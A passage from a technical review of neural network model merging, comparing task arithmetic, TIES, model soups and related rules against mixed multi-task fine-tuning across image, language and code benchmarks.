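They diverge at the second update, because each specialist now computes its gradient at its own new position. Write g_t for ∇L_t(θ₀), G for the sum of all the g_t, and H_t for the matrix of second derivatives of L_t, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Expanding the second gradients around θ₀ gives

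merged: θ₀ − 2ληG + λη² Σ H_t g_t

mixed: θ₀ − 2ληG + λη² Σ H_t (λG)

merged − mixed = λη² Σ H_t (g_t − λG), plus terms of order η³

Everything proportional to η cancels. What remains is a curvature term, because each specialist has moved along its own gradient and the mixed run has moved along the combined one. (The theorem in the paper omits a factor of −λ from this term; the formula here agrees with the end of its proof.)

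An example with a single weight shows how much this can matter. The weight w starts at 0. Loss A is ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. Loss B is (3/2)(w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1 and has three times the curvature of A. The specialists use a learning rate of 0.1. With λ = ½, the merge is a plain average, and the matching mixed run uses a learning rate of 0.05.

| Updates | Specialist A | Specialist B | Merged | Mixed |
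|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | −0.51 | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.65 | −0.97 | −0.16 | −0.45 |
| Until convergence | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.50 |

After two updates the gap is 0.02, as the formula predicts. By the end of training, the specialists' changes cancel out and the merged model equals the base checkpoint, while the mixed run has reached the weight with the lowest total loss. Plain averaging does not account for B's loss being more sensitive to this weight. Weighting each specialist by the curvature of its loss, which Fisher averaging approximates, would give (1 × 1 + 3 × (−1)) / 4 = −0.5 and match the mixed run.

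With k updates, the curvature term sums k(k − 1)/2 contributions of this kind, so it can grow roughly with (kη)². A smaller learning rate therefore doesn't help if training lasts proportionally longer. Zhou and colleagues also give an upper bound on the error for feed-forward networks, but it contains the factor |λT − 1|, where T is the number of tasks. This factor is zero for any plain average, where λ = 1/T. The merge in the table is a plain average with a nonzero error, so the bound's constants are not reliable.

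#### The test on seven vision benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned image models on seven benchmarks and merged them either after one epoch or after full training. The two merges had similar accuracy. The first epoch contributed the largest share of the total gradient norm, though less clearly on RESISC45 (satellite images) and DTD (textures). Gradients over the first five epochs stayed close in direction to the first epoch's, with cosine similarities above 0.8.

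This suggests that much of a long task vector still points in the direction of the early gradients. But it supports the theory only indirectly, because the experiment compared two merges with each other. Measuring the gap in the theorem would require comparing a merge with a mixed run of the same length.

The theory also predicts that merging more often helps. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work that alternated short fine-tuning runs with merging. In that work, more frequent merging consistently gave better multi-task results for a fixed training budget. If each round lasted one full-batch update, the procedure would be mixed training, and the specialists would no longer be independent.

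#### What is proved and what is extrapolated

The proof establishes exact equality after one full-batch update and a second-order gap after several, for small learning rates and smooth losses. It doesn't cover the way developers usually train:

- **Minibatches.** Ordinary fine-tuning makes many updates per epoch, each on a small sample of the data. The curvature error therefore appears within the first epoch, along with sampling noise that the proof leaves out.
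- **Adam.** This common optimiser rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so its first update moves every weight by about the learning rate. In the one-weight example, A would move up and B down by the same amount. Their average would be 0, while the mixed run would move down. The equality fails at the very first update.
- **Long training.** The expansion is useful only while the higher-order terms are small, and nothing in the proof guarantees this for a fully trained specialist.

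Merging can therefore reasonably be treated as approximate mixed training when the specialists' weights have changed only a little. Applying this to fully trained language models is an extrapolation that needs experimental support.

### The dispute over cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two task vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal). Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks are usually close to orthogonal, and suggested that this is why they interfere so little. Cosine similarity is convenient because computing it requires no data.

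But orthogonal task vectors can still interfere badly. Suppose task A needs the first of two weights to rise by 1 and the second to stay exactly the same, so its task vector is (1, 0). If task B's vector is (0, 1), the cosine between them is zero, yet adding B's vector changes the second weight, which A needs unchanged. A zero in a task vector can mean that the task doesn't use that weight or that the weight was already right, and the cosine is the same in both cases.

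Up to second order, adding B's vector changes A's loss by

g_Aᵀτ_B + τ_AᵀH_Aτ_B + ½τ_BᵀH_Aτ_B

The dot product τ_Aᵀτ_B doesn't appear in this expression. Xiong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Model Merging via Adaptive Weight Disentanglement*, introduce it through two approximations. They drop the terms with H_A and replace the gradient g_A with a negative multiple of τ_A, because a task vector is an accumulation of gradients. Under these approximations, orthogonal task vectors don't interfere. The replacement is exact after one full-batch update and gets less accurate with more training. Taken literally, the result also implies that task vectors pointing in similar directions lower each other's loss, since g_A points the opposite way from τ_A.

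Xiong and colleagues' method, adaptive weight disentanglement, finds a short vector δ and subtracts it from every task vector to make them more orthogonal. On eight image tasks with the smallest model, this raised task arithmetic's accuracy from 69.1% to 75.2%. They then reversed the objective to make the vectors more alike. The specialists still averaged 90.6% on their own, but the merged model fell to 31.8%, below the pretrained model's 48.0%.

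Marczak, Magistri and colleagues (2025), in *No Task Left Behind*, found no clear relation between how much of its gain a task retained after merging and the cosine between its task vector and the merged vector. Retained gain was instead predicted by subspace alignment, the share of a specialist's change that lies within the main output directions of the merged change, with a correlation of 0.88 across eight tasks. Tasks that shared directions with others, such as recognising digits and traffic signs, kept more of their gains than tasks that shared less, such as recognising textures, car models and scenes. One would expect the reverse if orthogonality protected a task.

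McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts these papers and treats the reversed experiment as direct causal evidence that cosine matters, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion.

 

Xiong and colleagues added the same δ to every task vector. A single specialist contains one copy of δ, but a merge of eight specialists at λ = 0.3 contains 2.4 copies. The merged model may have collapsed because it moved too far in that direction. This shows that repeating a shared change can be harmful, but not that nearly orthogonal vectors are safe to add.

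The negative result in *No Task Left Behind* is also limited, because it uses each task vector's cosine with the sum of all the task vectors, not the cosine between pairs of tasks. If eight task vectors are orthogonal and equally long, each has a cosine of 1/√8, or about 0.35, with their sum, so the cosines may have varied too little for any correlation to show. The positive result rests on only eight tasks, which also differ in difficulty, but an intervention supports it. When Marczak and colleagues gave all the directions in the merged change the same strength, alignment and accuracy rose together. On ViT-B/16, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 90.6%.

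The two sets of results are compatible if sharing directions helps until the merged model overshoots along them. Subtracting δ and evening out the strengths would both reduce that overshoot. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

Vectors with billions of entries should also have a small cosine by default. McClendon generated pairs of random LoRA adapters and found cosines below 0.0001, whereas two trained RL specialists had cosines of 0.06 to 0.10. It would be more informative to measure how much one specialist's vector changes the outputs on another task's inputs, as in the requirement from Iurada and colleagues, but this requires data from the other task.

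### Where the gradient argument fails for reinforcement learning

In RL, the training examples change along with the weights, because the model generates them. The objective for task t is the expected reward

J_t(θ) = E[R_t(y)], with attempts y drawn from π_θ

where π_θ is the model's current probability distribution over attempts, also called its policy. The gradient is the average of R_t(y)∇log π_θ(y) over those attempts.

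For the first update, every specialist and the mixed run draw attempts from the same policy, because they all start from the base checkpoint. With exact gradients and plain gradient ascent, the sum of the task vectors again equals one mixed update. With a finite sample of attempts, the two are equal on average.

The argument fails at the second update. The proof expands the gradient of one fixed training loss around a nearby point, but by then the coding specialist draws attempts from its own updated policy and the mixed run draws them from a different one. In McClendon's experiments, for example, each update used six fresh attempts per task. Because the two runs now train on different examples, the second derivatives of a loss on fixed examples don't capture the whole difference between their gradients.

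One repair is to expand the expected reward J_t itself. Its second derivative is the average of

R_t(y) [∇²log π_θ(y) + ∇log π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y)ᵀ]

The second part accounts for changes in which attempts the model makes. With exact gradients and a smooth policy, merging and mixed training would again differ only at second order. A useful guarantee would also need a bound on this curvature during training. Such a bound is harder to get for agentic tasks, because log π_θ(y) sums contributions from every token the model generates over many turns. The proof would also have to handle sampling noise and the clipping and reward adjustments that practical RL algorithms use.

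Another fix is to collect attempts from the base checkpoint once and train every run on them. The supervised proof then applies to a fixed loss on those attempts, but the model no longer learns from its own new behaviour. Reweighting old attempts by how likely the current policy is to make them would correct for this in principle. But over a long attempt, the weight is a product of many probability ratios and can become extremely large or small.

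Weight disentanglement has a related problem with agents, because the condition covers a fixed set of inputs for each task, but an agent's actions determine what it sees next. A merged agent that makes one unusual tool call may reach a state that none of the specialists encountered in training, and their good behaviour on familiar inputs doesn't guarantee that the merged agent will behave well there.

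## Experiments on image classifiers and small language tasks

The first experiments to make merging look practical used image classifiers and language models small enough to fine-tune hundreds of times. The earliest influential ones, from 2022, averaged models from several training runs on a single task. Later that year, other experiments combined models trained on different tasks, and researchers still use the eight image tasks from that work as the standard test of a new merge rule.

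### Many runs on one task

A developer who fine-tunes a model usually tries many training settings, keeps the best run and deletes the rest. Wortsman and colleagues asked whether the discarded runs could be useful. They fine-tuned the smallest CLIP image model 72 times on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, with randomly chosen settings. The learning rate varied by a factor of 100, the number of passes over the data ranged from 4 to 16, and some runs used much more heavily distorted images than others.

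The greedy soup included 5 of the 72 runs. It beat the best single run by only 0.65 percentage points on ImageNet but by 2.9 points on the five sets of unusual images, where the uniform soup beat that same run by 3.6 points.

The result on unusual images is probably the more useful one. The two best runs differed by half a point on ImageNet but by four points on the unusual images (47.83% and 43.87%), so a developer who picks a single run by its ImageNet score is partly relying on luck for how well it does on other images. Averaging the runs reduces that risk. A greedily chosen ensemble beat the greedy soup by 0.9 points on ImageNet but did worse than the soups on the unusual images.

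Wortsman and colleagues reached their record 90.94% with a greedy soup of 14 runs, chosen from 58 fine-tuning runs of a much larger image model, ViT-G. Comparing the soup with the best single run, which scored 90.78%, slightly understates the benefit, because that run is the one that did best on the test set. The run that held-out data would have selected scored 90.72%, and the soup significantly outperformed it on all but one test set.

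Averaging didn't always work. When two runs used a high learning rate, accuracy fell along the line between their weights, which is one reason the greedy procedure rejects so many runs. Gains were also smaller for a model pretrained on fewer and less varied images.

The gains were smaller again on text. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned five language models (two sizes of BERT and three of T5) 32 times on each of four classification tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The greedy soup beat the best single run in 10 of the 20 combinations of model and task and tied in the other 10. It would be expected never to score lower if they chose each soup on the same validation examples that they report. Some of the gains are tiny. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller BERT rose from 61.0% to 61.7%, a difference of two examples out of 277.

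Uniform soups of text models sometimes failed completely. The larger BERT fell from 88.8 to 15.8 on a paraphrase task, and T5-large fell from 61.7 to 0 on judging whether sentences are grammatical. The learning rates in this sweep varied by a factor of 1,000, so some runs probably ended up too far from the others for averaging to work.

Soups are weak evidence for combining different skills, because every run in a soup has already learned the task. The greedy procedure could discard 67 of 72 runs and still do no worse than the best single run. A developer merging coding, tool-use and refusal specialists can't discard models as safely, because dropping a refusal specialist that lowers the coding score would also remove the refusal skill.

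One experiment in the appendix does merge models trained on different datasets. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the pretrained CLIP model with six models, each fine-tuned on a different image dataset. The averaged model was 6.4 points more accurate than the pretrained model on CIFAR-100, a dataset none of the six had trained on. The experiment therefore measured transfer to a new task, not whether the averaged model could still do the six original tasks.

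### Adding different tasks

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of CLIP on each of eight datasets: car models, textures, scenes, traffic signs, two sets of satellite images and two sets of handwritten or photographed digits. They trained each copy for 2,000 steps of 128 images. They then merged every possible subset of the eight task vectors and divided the merged model's accuracy on each task by the accuracy of the copy fine-tuned on that task alone.

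With all eight vectors, the best merge averaged 91.2% of the specialists' accuracy, down from 98.9% for pairs. The score rises with each added vector when averaged over all eight tasks, because the merged model gains a skill it didn't have, but falls when averaged over only the tasks in the merge, because each new vector disturbs the others. Both averages are correct, but the second shows how much accuracy the existing tasks lose when another is added.

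Ilharco and colleagues also trained one model on all eight datasets together. This mixed run reached 99.4% of the specialists' accuracy, compared with 91.2% for the merge. They trained it with the same settings as a specialist. If those included the 2,000 steps, the mixed run did better with an eighth of the total training. They still argued for merging because it is modular, so a developer can add a task without another round of fine-tuning or anyone's training data.

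The language experiments were a harder test in one respect, because other people had trained the models. Ilharco and colleagues downloaded six popular T5 checkpoints for sentiment analysis, two kinds of question answering, news summarisation, writing questions, and writing sentences from given words. Merged pairs averaged 96.7% of the specialists' scores. Results varied more between pairs than for images, and some merged models beat the specialists.

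On the four GLUE tasks, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average score by 21 points. Ilharco and colleagues gained only another half-point by adding public task vectors.

#### Task analogies

Task vectors can also stand in for missing training data. Suppose a developer wants to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews but has labels only for Amazon reviews. Ilharco and colleagues built a vector for the missing task like this:

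τ(Yelp sentiment) = τ(Amazon sentiment) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)

The two text vectors come from training on unlabelled reviews, and their difference is supposed to capture how Yelp's language differs from Amazon's. The table compares the resulting model with one trained on the other site's labels and one trained on the target site's labels.

| Accuracy (%) | T5-small | T5-base | T5-large |
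|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp: trained on Amazon labels | 88.6 | 92.3 | 95.0 |
| Yelp: analogy | 89.9 | 93.0 | 95.1 |
| Yelp: trained on Yelp labels | 91.1 | 93.4 | 95.5 |
| Amazon: trained on Yelp labels | 87.9 | 90.8 | 94.8 |
| Amazon: analogy | 89.0 | 92.7 | 95.2 |
| Amazon: trained on Amazon labels | 90.2 | 93.2 | 95.5 |

The analogy improved accuracy every time, usually closing about half or more of the gap between the model trained on the wrong site and the one trained on the right site. But that gap was at most 2.5 points, so there was little to recover.

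In a second test, the missing data were photographs or sketches of particular objects, and the vectors came from the other three combinations of object set and style. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points on average across three CLIP models, about as much as a hundred labelled examples would have added. Nearly all the gain was on sketches. On photographs, where the pretrained models were already 86% to 96% accurate, accuracy rose by less than one point.

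In the smallest experiment, Ilharco and colleagues tested an analogy using 50 web images each of kings, queens, men and women. They built a classifier for each category from vectors for the other three. They deliberately gave the target category an uninformative name, so the pretrained model scored zero. With the combined vectors, the largest CLIP model recognised all the queens and the smallest recognised 42%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by about one point.

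### The loss with seven and eight tasks

The TIES paper by Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) showed far more clearly how much performance drops when many tasks are merged. They merged eight specialists on the same image tasks and seven on language tasks such as question answering, with mixed training as a comparison throughout. Every merge in this table except the plain average uses settings tuned on validation data.

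| Average score (%) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | T5-base | T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 65.8 | 79.6 | 65.9 | 59.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 70.1 | 84.5 | 73.2 | 73.3 |
| TIES | 73.6 | 86.0 | 73.9 | 76.9 |
| Mixed training | 88.9 | 93.5 | 83.6 | 88.1 |
| Separate specialists | 90.5 | 94.2 | 82.8 | 88.8 |

TIES was the best merging method in every column, but mixed training beat it by 7.5 to 15.3 points. On T5-base, the mixed model also beat the specialists, presumably because training on some tasks improved performance on others. Merging can't reproduce that benefit directly, since each specialist trains on only its own task.

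The performance lost by merging grew quickly with the number of tasks. On T5-large, going from two tasks to seven increased the loss from plain averaging from about 10% of the specialists' performance to about a third. The loss rose from almost nothing to about 17% for task arithmetic and 13% for TIES. In their slides on TIES, *Resolving Interference When Merging Models*, Yadav, Tam and Choshen plot all three rules from two to seven tasks and conclude that TIES scales better.

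Larger image models lost less accuracy when merged. TIES scored 8 points below the specialists on ViT-L/14, compared with 17 points below on ViT-B/32. Part of this difference comes from the larger model's higher accuracy before fine-tuning. The two models are closer in the share of the specialists' fine-tuning gain that TIES kept, which was roughly 73% on the larger model and 60% on the smaller one.

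### The same benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Later papers have kept these tasks and models, so progress is fairly easy to follow. In 2025, Iurada and colleagues re-ran the older methods alongside their own, TaLoS, which trains only the weights to which the pretrained model is least sensitive. Each cell gives absolute accuracy, then, in brackets, accuracy relative to that method's own specialists.

| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | T5-small | T5-large |
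|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 47.7 | 65.5 | 55.7 | 51.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 71.3 (76.9) | 86.1 (90.1) | 65.0 (88.0) | 75.4 (85.3) |
| TIES | 74.8 (82.8) | 88.2 (92.6) | 62.5 (94.8) | 74.3 (86.4) |
| DARE | 70.9 (76.6) | 86.0 (90.0) | 63.9 (89.1) | 76.2 (86.5) |
| Tangent-space fine-tuning | 76.7 (85.9) | 88.3 (93.0) | 64.1 (86.6) | 69.4 (79.0) |
| TaLoS | 79.7 (90.7) | 88.4 (95.2) | 65.0 (97.2) | 79.1 (90.6) |

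TaLoS has the highest relative accuracy everywhere, but on T5-small its absolute accuracy is 65.0%, the same as that of ordinary task arithmetic. The relative figures differ because the TaLoS specialists were less accurate before merging. Dividing absolute by relative accuracy implies that they averaged roughly 67%, compared with 74% for the ordinary specialists. Training fewer weights made the specialists easier to merge but less accurate. The effect is stronger for TIES, which has a lower absolute score than task arithmetic on T5-small but a relative score almost seven points higher.

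TaLoS also has the highest absolute accuracy on the other models in the table. Its advantage is large on ViT-B/32 and T5-large, but only 0.1 points on ViT-L/14. TaLoS requires control over how the specialists are trained, so it doesn't help with models downloaded from elsewhere. Iurada and colleagues compare it with other merging methods, and their main results don't include a mixed fine-tuning run.

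Merging rules that work on whole matrices have since nearly closed the gap with mixed training on this benchmark, without changing the training. Zhang and colleagues reached 87.1% with DC-Merge on ViT-B/32, less than two points below the 88.9% that Yadav and colleagues measured for mixed training. The gap was 15 points for TIES in 2023. The 87.1% and 88.9% come from different papers and possibly from specialists of different quality, so the true gap could be somewhat larger or smaller.

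The same isn't true of specialists trained with LoRA. Zhang and colleagues found that their retained gain on ViT-B/32 averaged 37% with DC-Merge, 10% with TSV-M and 3% with task arithmetic. Even before merging, these specialists did badly on each other's tasks, in the worst cases reaching less than a quarter of the pretrained model's accuracy.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* that a merged model can beat its specialists. They start from a merged model and repeatedly push it further from the pretrained weights, with a separate scale for each block of weights. After four rounds, their ViT-B/32 model exceeded the specialists' accuracy. But they learned the scales by gradient descent on labelled examples from all the target tasks, which is a light form of mixed training and needs the pooled data that merging is supposed to avoid. Without labels, the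 method improved only slightly on the initial merge, from 82.9% to 83.9% on ViT-B/32 and from 90.2% to 90.8% on ViT-L/14.

### What these tests leave out

These experiments establish that one set of weights can hold the changes from several separate training runs, and that the merged model can do all the tasks much better than the pretrained one. Several groups have found this on the same models, so it isn't in doubt. It is less clear how far the finding applies to chat models or agents, because the tests are easy in ways that affect whether it would carry over.

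In the image experiments, the researchers specify which task the merged model is doing. CLIP has one part for images and one for text. The text part converts the names of the possible classes into a classification layer, and CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with those names. Ilharco and colleagues froze this layer during fine-tuning and merged only the image part. Each dataset has its own layer containing only its own classes, so a merged model given a satellite photograph can choose only among types of land, not digits or car models. A chat model has a single output layer and has to infer from the prompt whether it should write code, call a tool or refuse.

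The king and queen experiment is a partial exception, because the new category had to compete with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The T5 experiments are another, because T5 writes its answers as text, using the same output layer for every task. The merges still worked reasonably well. But for the GLUE tasks, Ilharco and colleagues computed the model's probability for each of two labels and took the more probable one, instead of letting the model write freely.

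A classifier can also become less confident in the right answer without becoming less accurate. If merging lowers its confidence from 90% to 50%, it still picks the right label as long as every other label is less likely. A model that samples its output token by token would make many more mistakes after the same change. Wortsman and colleagues found that soups improved accuracy but, unlike ensembles, didn't make a model's predicted probabilities match its accuracy any better.

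Errors in these benchmarks don't accumulate, either. If the model misreads one traffic sign, the next image is unaffected. But if a task takes 30 steps and all of them have to succeed, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 74% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 21%. A four-point drop in accuracy per step, small by the standards of these tables, lowers the share of tasks completed by 53 points. Real agents can notice some of their mistakes and recover, so the effect will often be milder, but a classification benchmark can't measure it.

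The training runs were also short and used low learning rates. Ilharco and colleagues found that a task vector reaches nearly its final direction early in training, and that merging two vectors saved after a few hundred steps worked about as well as merging the finished ones, though these are tasks that a pretrained model learns quickly. When they raised the learning rate, the merged model lost accuracy faster than the specialists did, and they suspect that high learning rates explain some of the uneven results with downloaded language models. A specialist trained at a higher learning rate can therefore do well on its own task and still merge badly.

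## Merging against mixed supervised fine-tuning in larger language models

Few experiments compare merging and mixed SFT on the same training data in a language model that writes free text. *Multi-task Code LLMs* (Zhu, Pavuluri and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Other studies cover more domains and many more specialist models, but their evidence on mixing is weaker.

### Two programming tasks

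Zhu and colleagues used two families of programming models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, each in a small size (1.3 to 1.5 billion weights) and a larger one (7 billion). They trained one specialist to write Python code from a description, using 268,000 programming problems, and another to write a short description of existing Python code, using 417,000 pairs of code and comments. For the mixed run, they shuffled the two datasets together and kept the other settings the same, so it processed as many examples as the two specialists combined.

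They merged the specialists with a plain average, TIES, DARE and DELLA. DELLA is a related rule that drops changes according to their size and keeps those whose signs agree. The table gives the average change from the specialists' scores over eight measures: four programming scores and four measures of how closely a generated description matches one written by a person.

| Change from specialists (%) | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | DeepSeek 7B |
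|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | −13.47 | −12.80 | −17.79 |
| Mixed SFT | −1.26 | −2.57 | −0.17 |
| Plain average | −7.19 | −4.51 | −2.35 |
| TIES | −10.40 | −3.01 | −2.27 |
| DARE | −7.11 | −4.41 | −0.01 |
| DELLA | −27.64 | −2.08 | −3.63 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should mix data for small models and merge specialist models for larger ones. The evidence for small models is fairly strong. On Qwen 1.5B, the best merge lost more than five times as much as the mixed model. On DeepSeek 1.3B, the mixed model lost 1.89% and again beat every merge.

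The evidence for merging is much weaker at 7 billion weights. The best merge beat the mixed model by about half a point on Qwen and by 0.16 points on DeepSeek. In each family, only one of the four merging rules beat mixing, and DELLA, the best rule on Qwen, was the worst on DeepSeek. Choosing the best of four merges by their test scores also gives merging four attempts against one for mixing. Zhu and colleagues tried only one mixture, in which about 61% of the examples were for summarisation. On average, the four merges lost 3.5% on Qwen and 2.1% on DeepSeek, more than the mixed model lost in either case.

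The abstract makes the result look stronger than the paper's results table does. In the abstract, the best merged Qwen 7B model scores 92.7% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The specialist scores 90.9%, a difference of three problems. The 92.7% figure doesn't appear in the table. The best merge there scores 90.2%, the same as the mixed model, and the other three merges score below the base checkpoint's 88.0%.

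The abstract also states that merging retained 96% of the specialists' performance on code generation. But the Qwen 7B base checkpoint already had about 96% of the specialist's performance, averaged over the four programming scores, so fine-tuning had added little for a merge to lose. Extra data also added little. Training on all the programming problems instead of a quarter of them raised the score on a stricter version of HumanEval only from 84.1% to 86.6%. Summarisation is a better test because the base checkpoint was much worse at it. Plain averaging and DARE, both poor at code generation on Qwen 7B, kept most of the improvement in summarisation.

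#### Can weight changes predict which route will work?

To look for an explanation, Zhu and colleagues computed the correlation between the two specialists' weight changes in each layer, a measure much like cosine similarity. The correlation was consistently high in the small models and substantially lower in the 7-billion-weight models. They propose that a small model has to use the same weights for both tasks, which causes interference, while a larger model has enough weights to use different ones.

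This explanation has problems. A high positive correlation means the specialists tended to change weights in the same direction, and a plain average keeps such changes at full size. Yet plain averaging lost over 7% on the small Qwen model. The larger models also trained with half the learning rate and half the batch size, so model size was not the only difference. With only two models of each size, the effect of correlation can't be separated from the effects of these other differences.

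The mixed model's weights also moved further from the base checkpoint than those of either specialist or most of the merges. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to more diverse training data. A simpler reason may be that the mixed run made about 1.6 times as many updates as the summarisation specialist and 2.6 times as many as the code specialist.

### Forty specialists in five domains

*MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested merging on a wider range of skills. It started from eight checkpoints, the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of two Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights. Each checkpoint was used to train five specialists, for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety. Nearly all the training was SFT, although the mathematics specialists with 8 or 9 billion weights also had some RL.

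The comparison includes RegMean and Localize-and-Stitch, which work differently from task arithmetic and TIES. RegMean uses sample data to choose each layer's weights so that the layer's outputs stay close to those of the specialists. Localize-and-Stitch finds a small set of weights that matter for each task and copies only the changes to those weights into the base checkpoint, averaging them where the sets overlap. The usual version learns which weights matter from training data, while a data-free version selects the weights that changed most.

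| Average over eight base checkpoints (%) | Five domains, relative to specialists | General tests, relative to base |
|---|---|---|
| Localize-and-Stitch | 89.7 | 87.8 |
| Localize-and-Stitch, data-free version | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| Consensus task arithmetic | 87.6 | 89.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| RegMean | 86.9 | 87.8 |
| TIES | 84.8 | 91.7 |
| Plain average | 83.1 | 91.0 |
| DARE | 83.1 | 87.1 |
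| Fisher averaging | 83.0 | 85.7 |

Consensus task arithmetic keeps only the weights that matter for at least two specialist models. It did slightly better than ordinary task arithmetic, but it required 35 tuning runs instead of 10.

Merged models rarely did as well as their specialists. Only one of the eight models, the instruction-tuned Gemma with 9 billion weights, averaged 100% or more under any merging rule. It did so under five of the nine rules in the table, and the best reached 106.5%.

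Merging worked better on larger and instruction-tuned checkpoints. Task arithmetic reached 72.9% on the pretrained Llama with 3 billion weights, 84.8% on the pretrained Llama with 8 billion, and 93.9% on the instruction-tuned 3-billion model. He and colleagues suggest that specialists trained from an instruction-tuned checkpoint diverge less because they share a longer training history. But an instruction-tuned checkpoint also starts with higher scores in these domains, which by itself raises the ratio.

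*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* tested Google's PaLM-2 models with 1 to 64 billion weights and also found that larger and instruction-tuned models were easier to merge. At larger sizes, more specialist models could be merged with less loss of performance. On tasks not included in training, large merged models even beat models trained on all the training tasks together. He and colleagues note that the study's tasks were fairly shallow, such as sentiment analysis and recognising paraphrases, so the results may not apply to coding or long answers.

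#### What mixing gained and lost

He and colleagues also trained mixed models on the five domains. These models generally did better than the merges within those domains, particularly when the tasks didn't conflict and a balanced mixture was possible. Training five specialists took about as much compute as training one mixed model, so merging didn't clearly save any.

Mixed models often did worse on other abilities, which He and colleagues tested with general knowledge, reading comprehension, medical questions and translation from French. Merging usually preserved more of the base checkpoint's abilities, and merges with a small scale or few changed weights lost the least. On the pretrained Llama with 8 billion weights, for example, TIES kept 80.8% of the base checkpoint's general performance, while task arithmetic kept only 68.5%.

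This is a real advantage, but it may come from staying close to the base checkpoint and have little to do with training separately. A developer can also average a mixed model with its base checkpoint, so a fair comparison of forgetting would do this and tune how far the mixed model moves back towards the base.

As at Cohere, evaluating candidate merges could take most of the time, because TIES and DARE each required testing 30 combinations of settings. Most of the benchmarks had no separate validation questions, so He and colleagues tuned on substitutes, such as multiple-choice science questions in place of mathematics questions. Better validation data might have improved the merges somewhat.

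### Merging whatever is publicly available

The specialists in MergeBench have distinct tasks and a common training procedure, but models on public repositories often have neither. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The 48 checkpoints included models for medicine, finance and mathematics, several with their refusals removed, and one for evaluating offers on the television show *Shark Tank*.

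For each base model, Hitit and colleagues drew 15 random sets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 checkpoints, and also merged all 12. They applied each rule to the same sets and measured average accuracy on 16 general benchmarks. The table gives the share of merges that beat the base checkpoint, followed by the average change in accuracy in percentage points.

| | Two checkpoints | Four checkpoints | All twelve |
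|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 49% (−0.02) | 88% (+0.50) | 100% (+1.02) |
| TIES | 78% (+0.11) | 85% (+0.14) | 75% (+0.13) |
| Model Stock | 53% (+0.02) | 77% (+0.06) | 100% (+0.13) |
| TSV-M | 22% (−1.41) | 22% (−1.75) | 0% (−2.36) |
| Iso-C | 33% (−0.47) | 30% (−1.23) | 0% (−5.36) |

Model Stock moves the base checkpoint part of the way toward the average of the specialists, and moves it less when their weight changes point in different directions. Iso-C gives every direction in the summed weight change the same strength. A sixth method, Subspace Boosting, strengthens only the weak directions and can be applied after another merging rule. When applied after task arithmetic, it averaged +1.07 points with all twelve checkpoints but −4.52 with two.

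Only a quarter of the individual checkpoints beat their base, and the checkpoints scored 1.11 points below it on average. Task arithmetic therefore merged models that were mostly worse than their base into one that was slightly better, which is closer to a model soup than to combining skills.

Comparing the merges with the best single checkpoint makes them look more successful than they were. For each base model, Hitit and colleagues used the best of all 12 checkpoints as the reference, whether or not it was in the merge. Task arithmetic with six or more checkpoints always beat this reference on three of the four base models. But on those three, the best checkpoint was hardly better than the base model or was worse. It scored lower than the base on both Qwen models and only 0.1 points higher on the smaller Llama. Only the 8-billion-parameter Llama had a checkpoint that was clearly better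 than the base, at 59.0% against 56.9%. No merge of four or more checkpoints beat that checkpoint, and the merge of all 12 scored 0.58 points below it.

The matrix-based rules did badly here, although closely related rules had nearly matched mixed training on image tasks. Iso-C and TSV-M moved the weights much further from the base checkpoint than task arithmetic did, and their accuracy fell as more models were merged. TIES stayed close to the base, partly because Hitit and colleagues set its scale to 0.1. In a separate test with only mathematics and medical specialists, merging both groups performed almost as well as merging each group alone. The poor results therefore seem to come from combining checkpoints with unclear or conflicting purposes, and they are weak evidence against merging specialists that a developer trained deliberately.

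### How long to train the specialists

A developer would normally train each specialist until its score stops improving. In *Less is More* (2025), Horoi, Belilovsky and colleagues tested whether this also produces the best merged model. They trained CLIP specialists on the eight standard image tasks for 2 to 2,048 steps, then merged specialists that had trained for the same number of steps. The table gives the merged models' accuracy, with the best training length in brackets.

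| Accuracy after merging (%) | Full fine-tuning, 2,048 steps | Full fine-tuning, best length | LoRA, 2,048 steps | LoRA, best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 65.9 | 65.9 (2,048) | 60.3 | 65.4 (128) |
| Task arithmetic | 69.8 | 72.7 (256) | 61.1 | 67.0 (128) |
| TIES | 73.8 | 75.8 (256) | 50.7 | 66.9 (128) |
| DARE | 69.6 | 72.6 (256) | 58.8 | 64.7 (64) |

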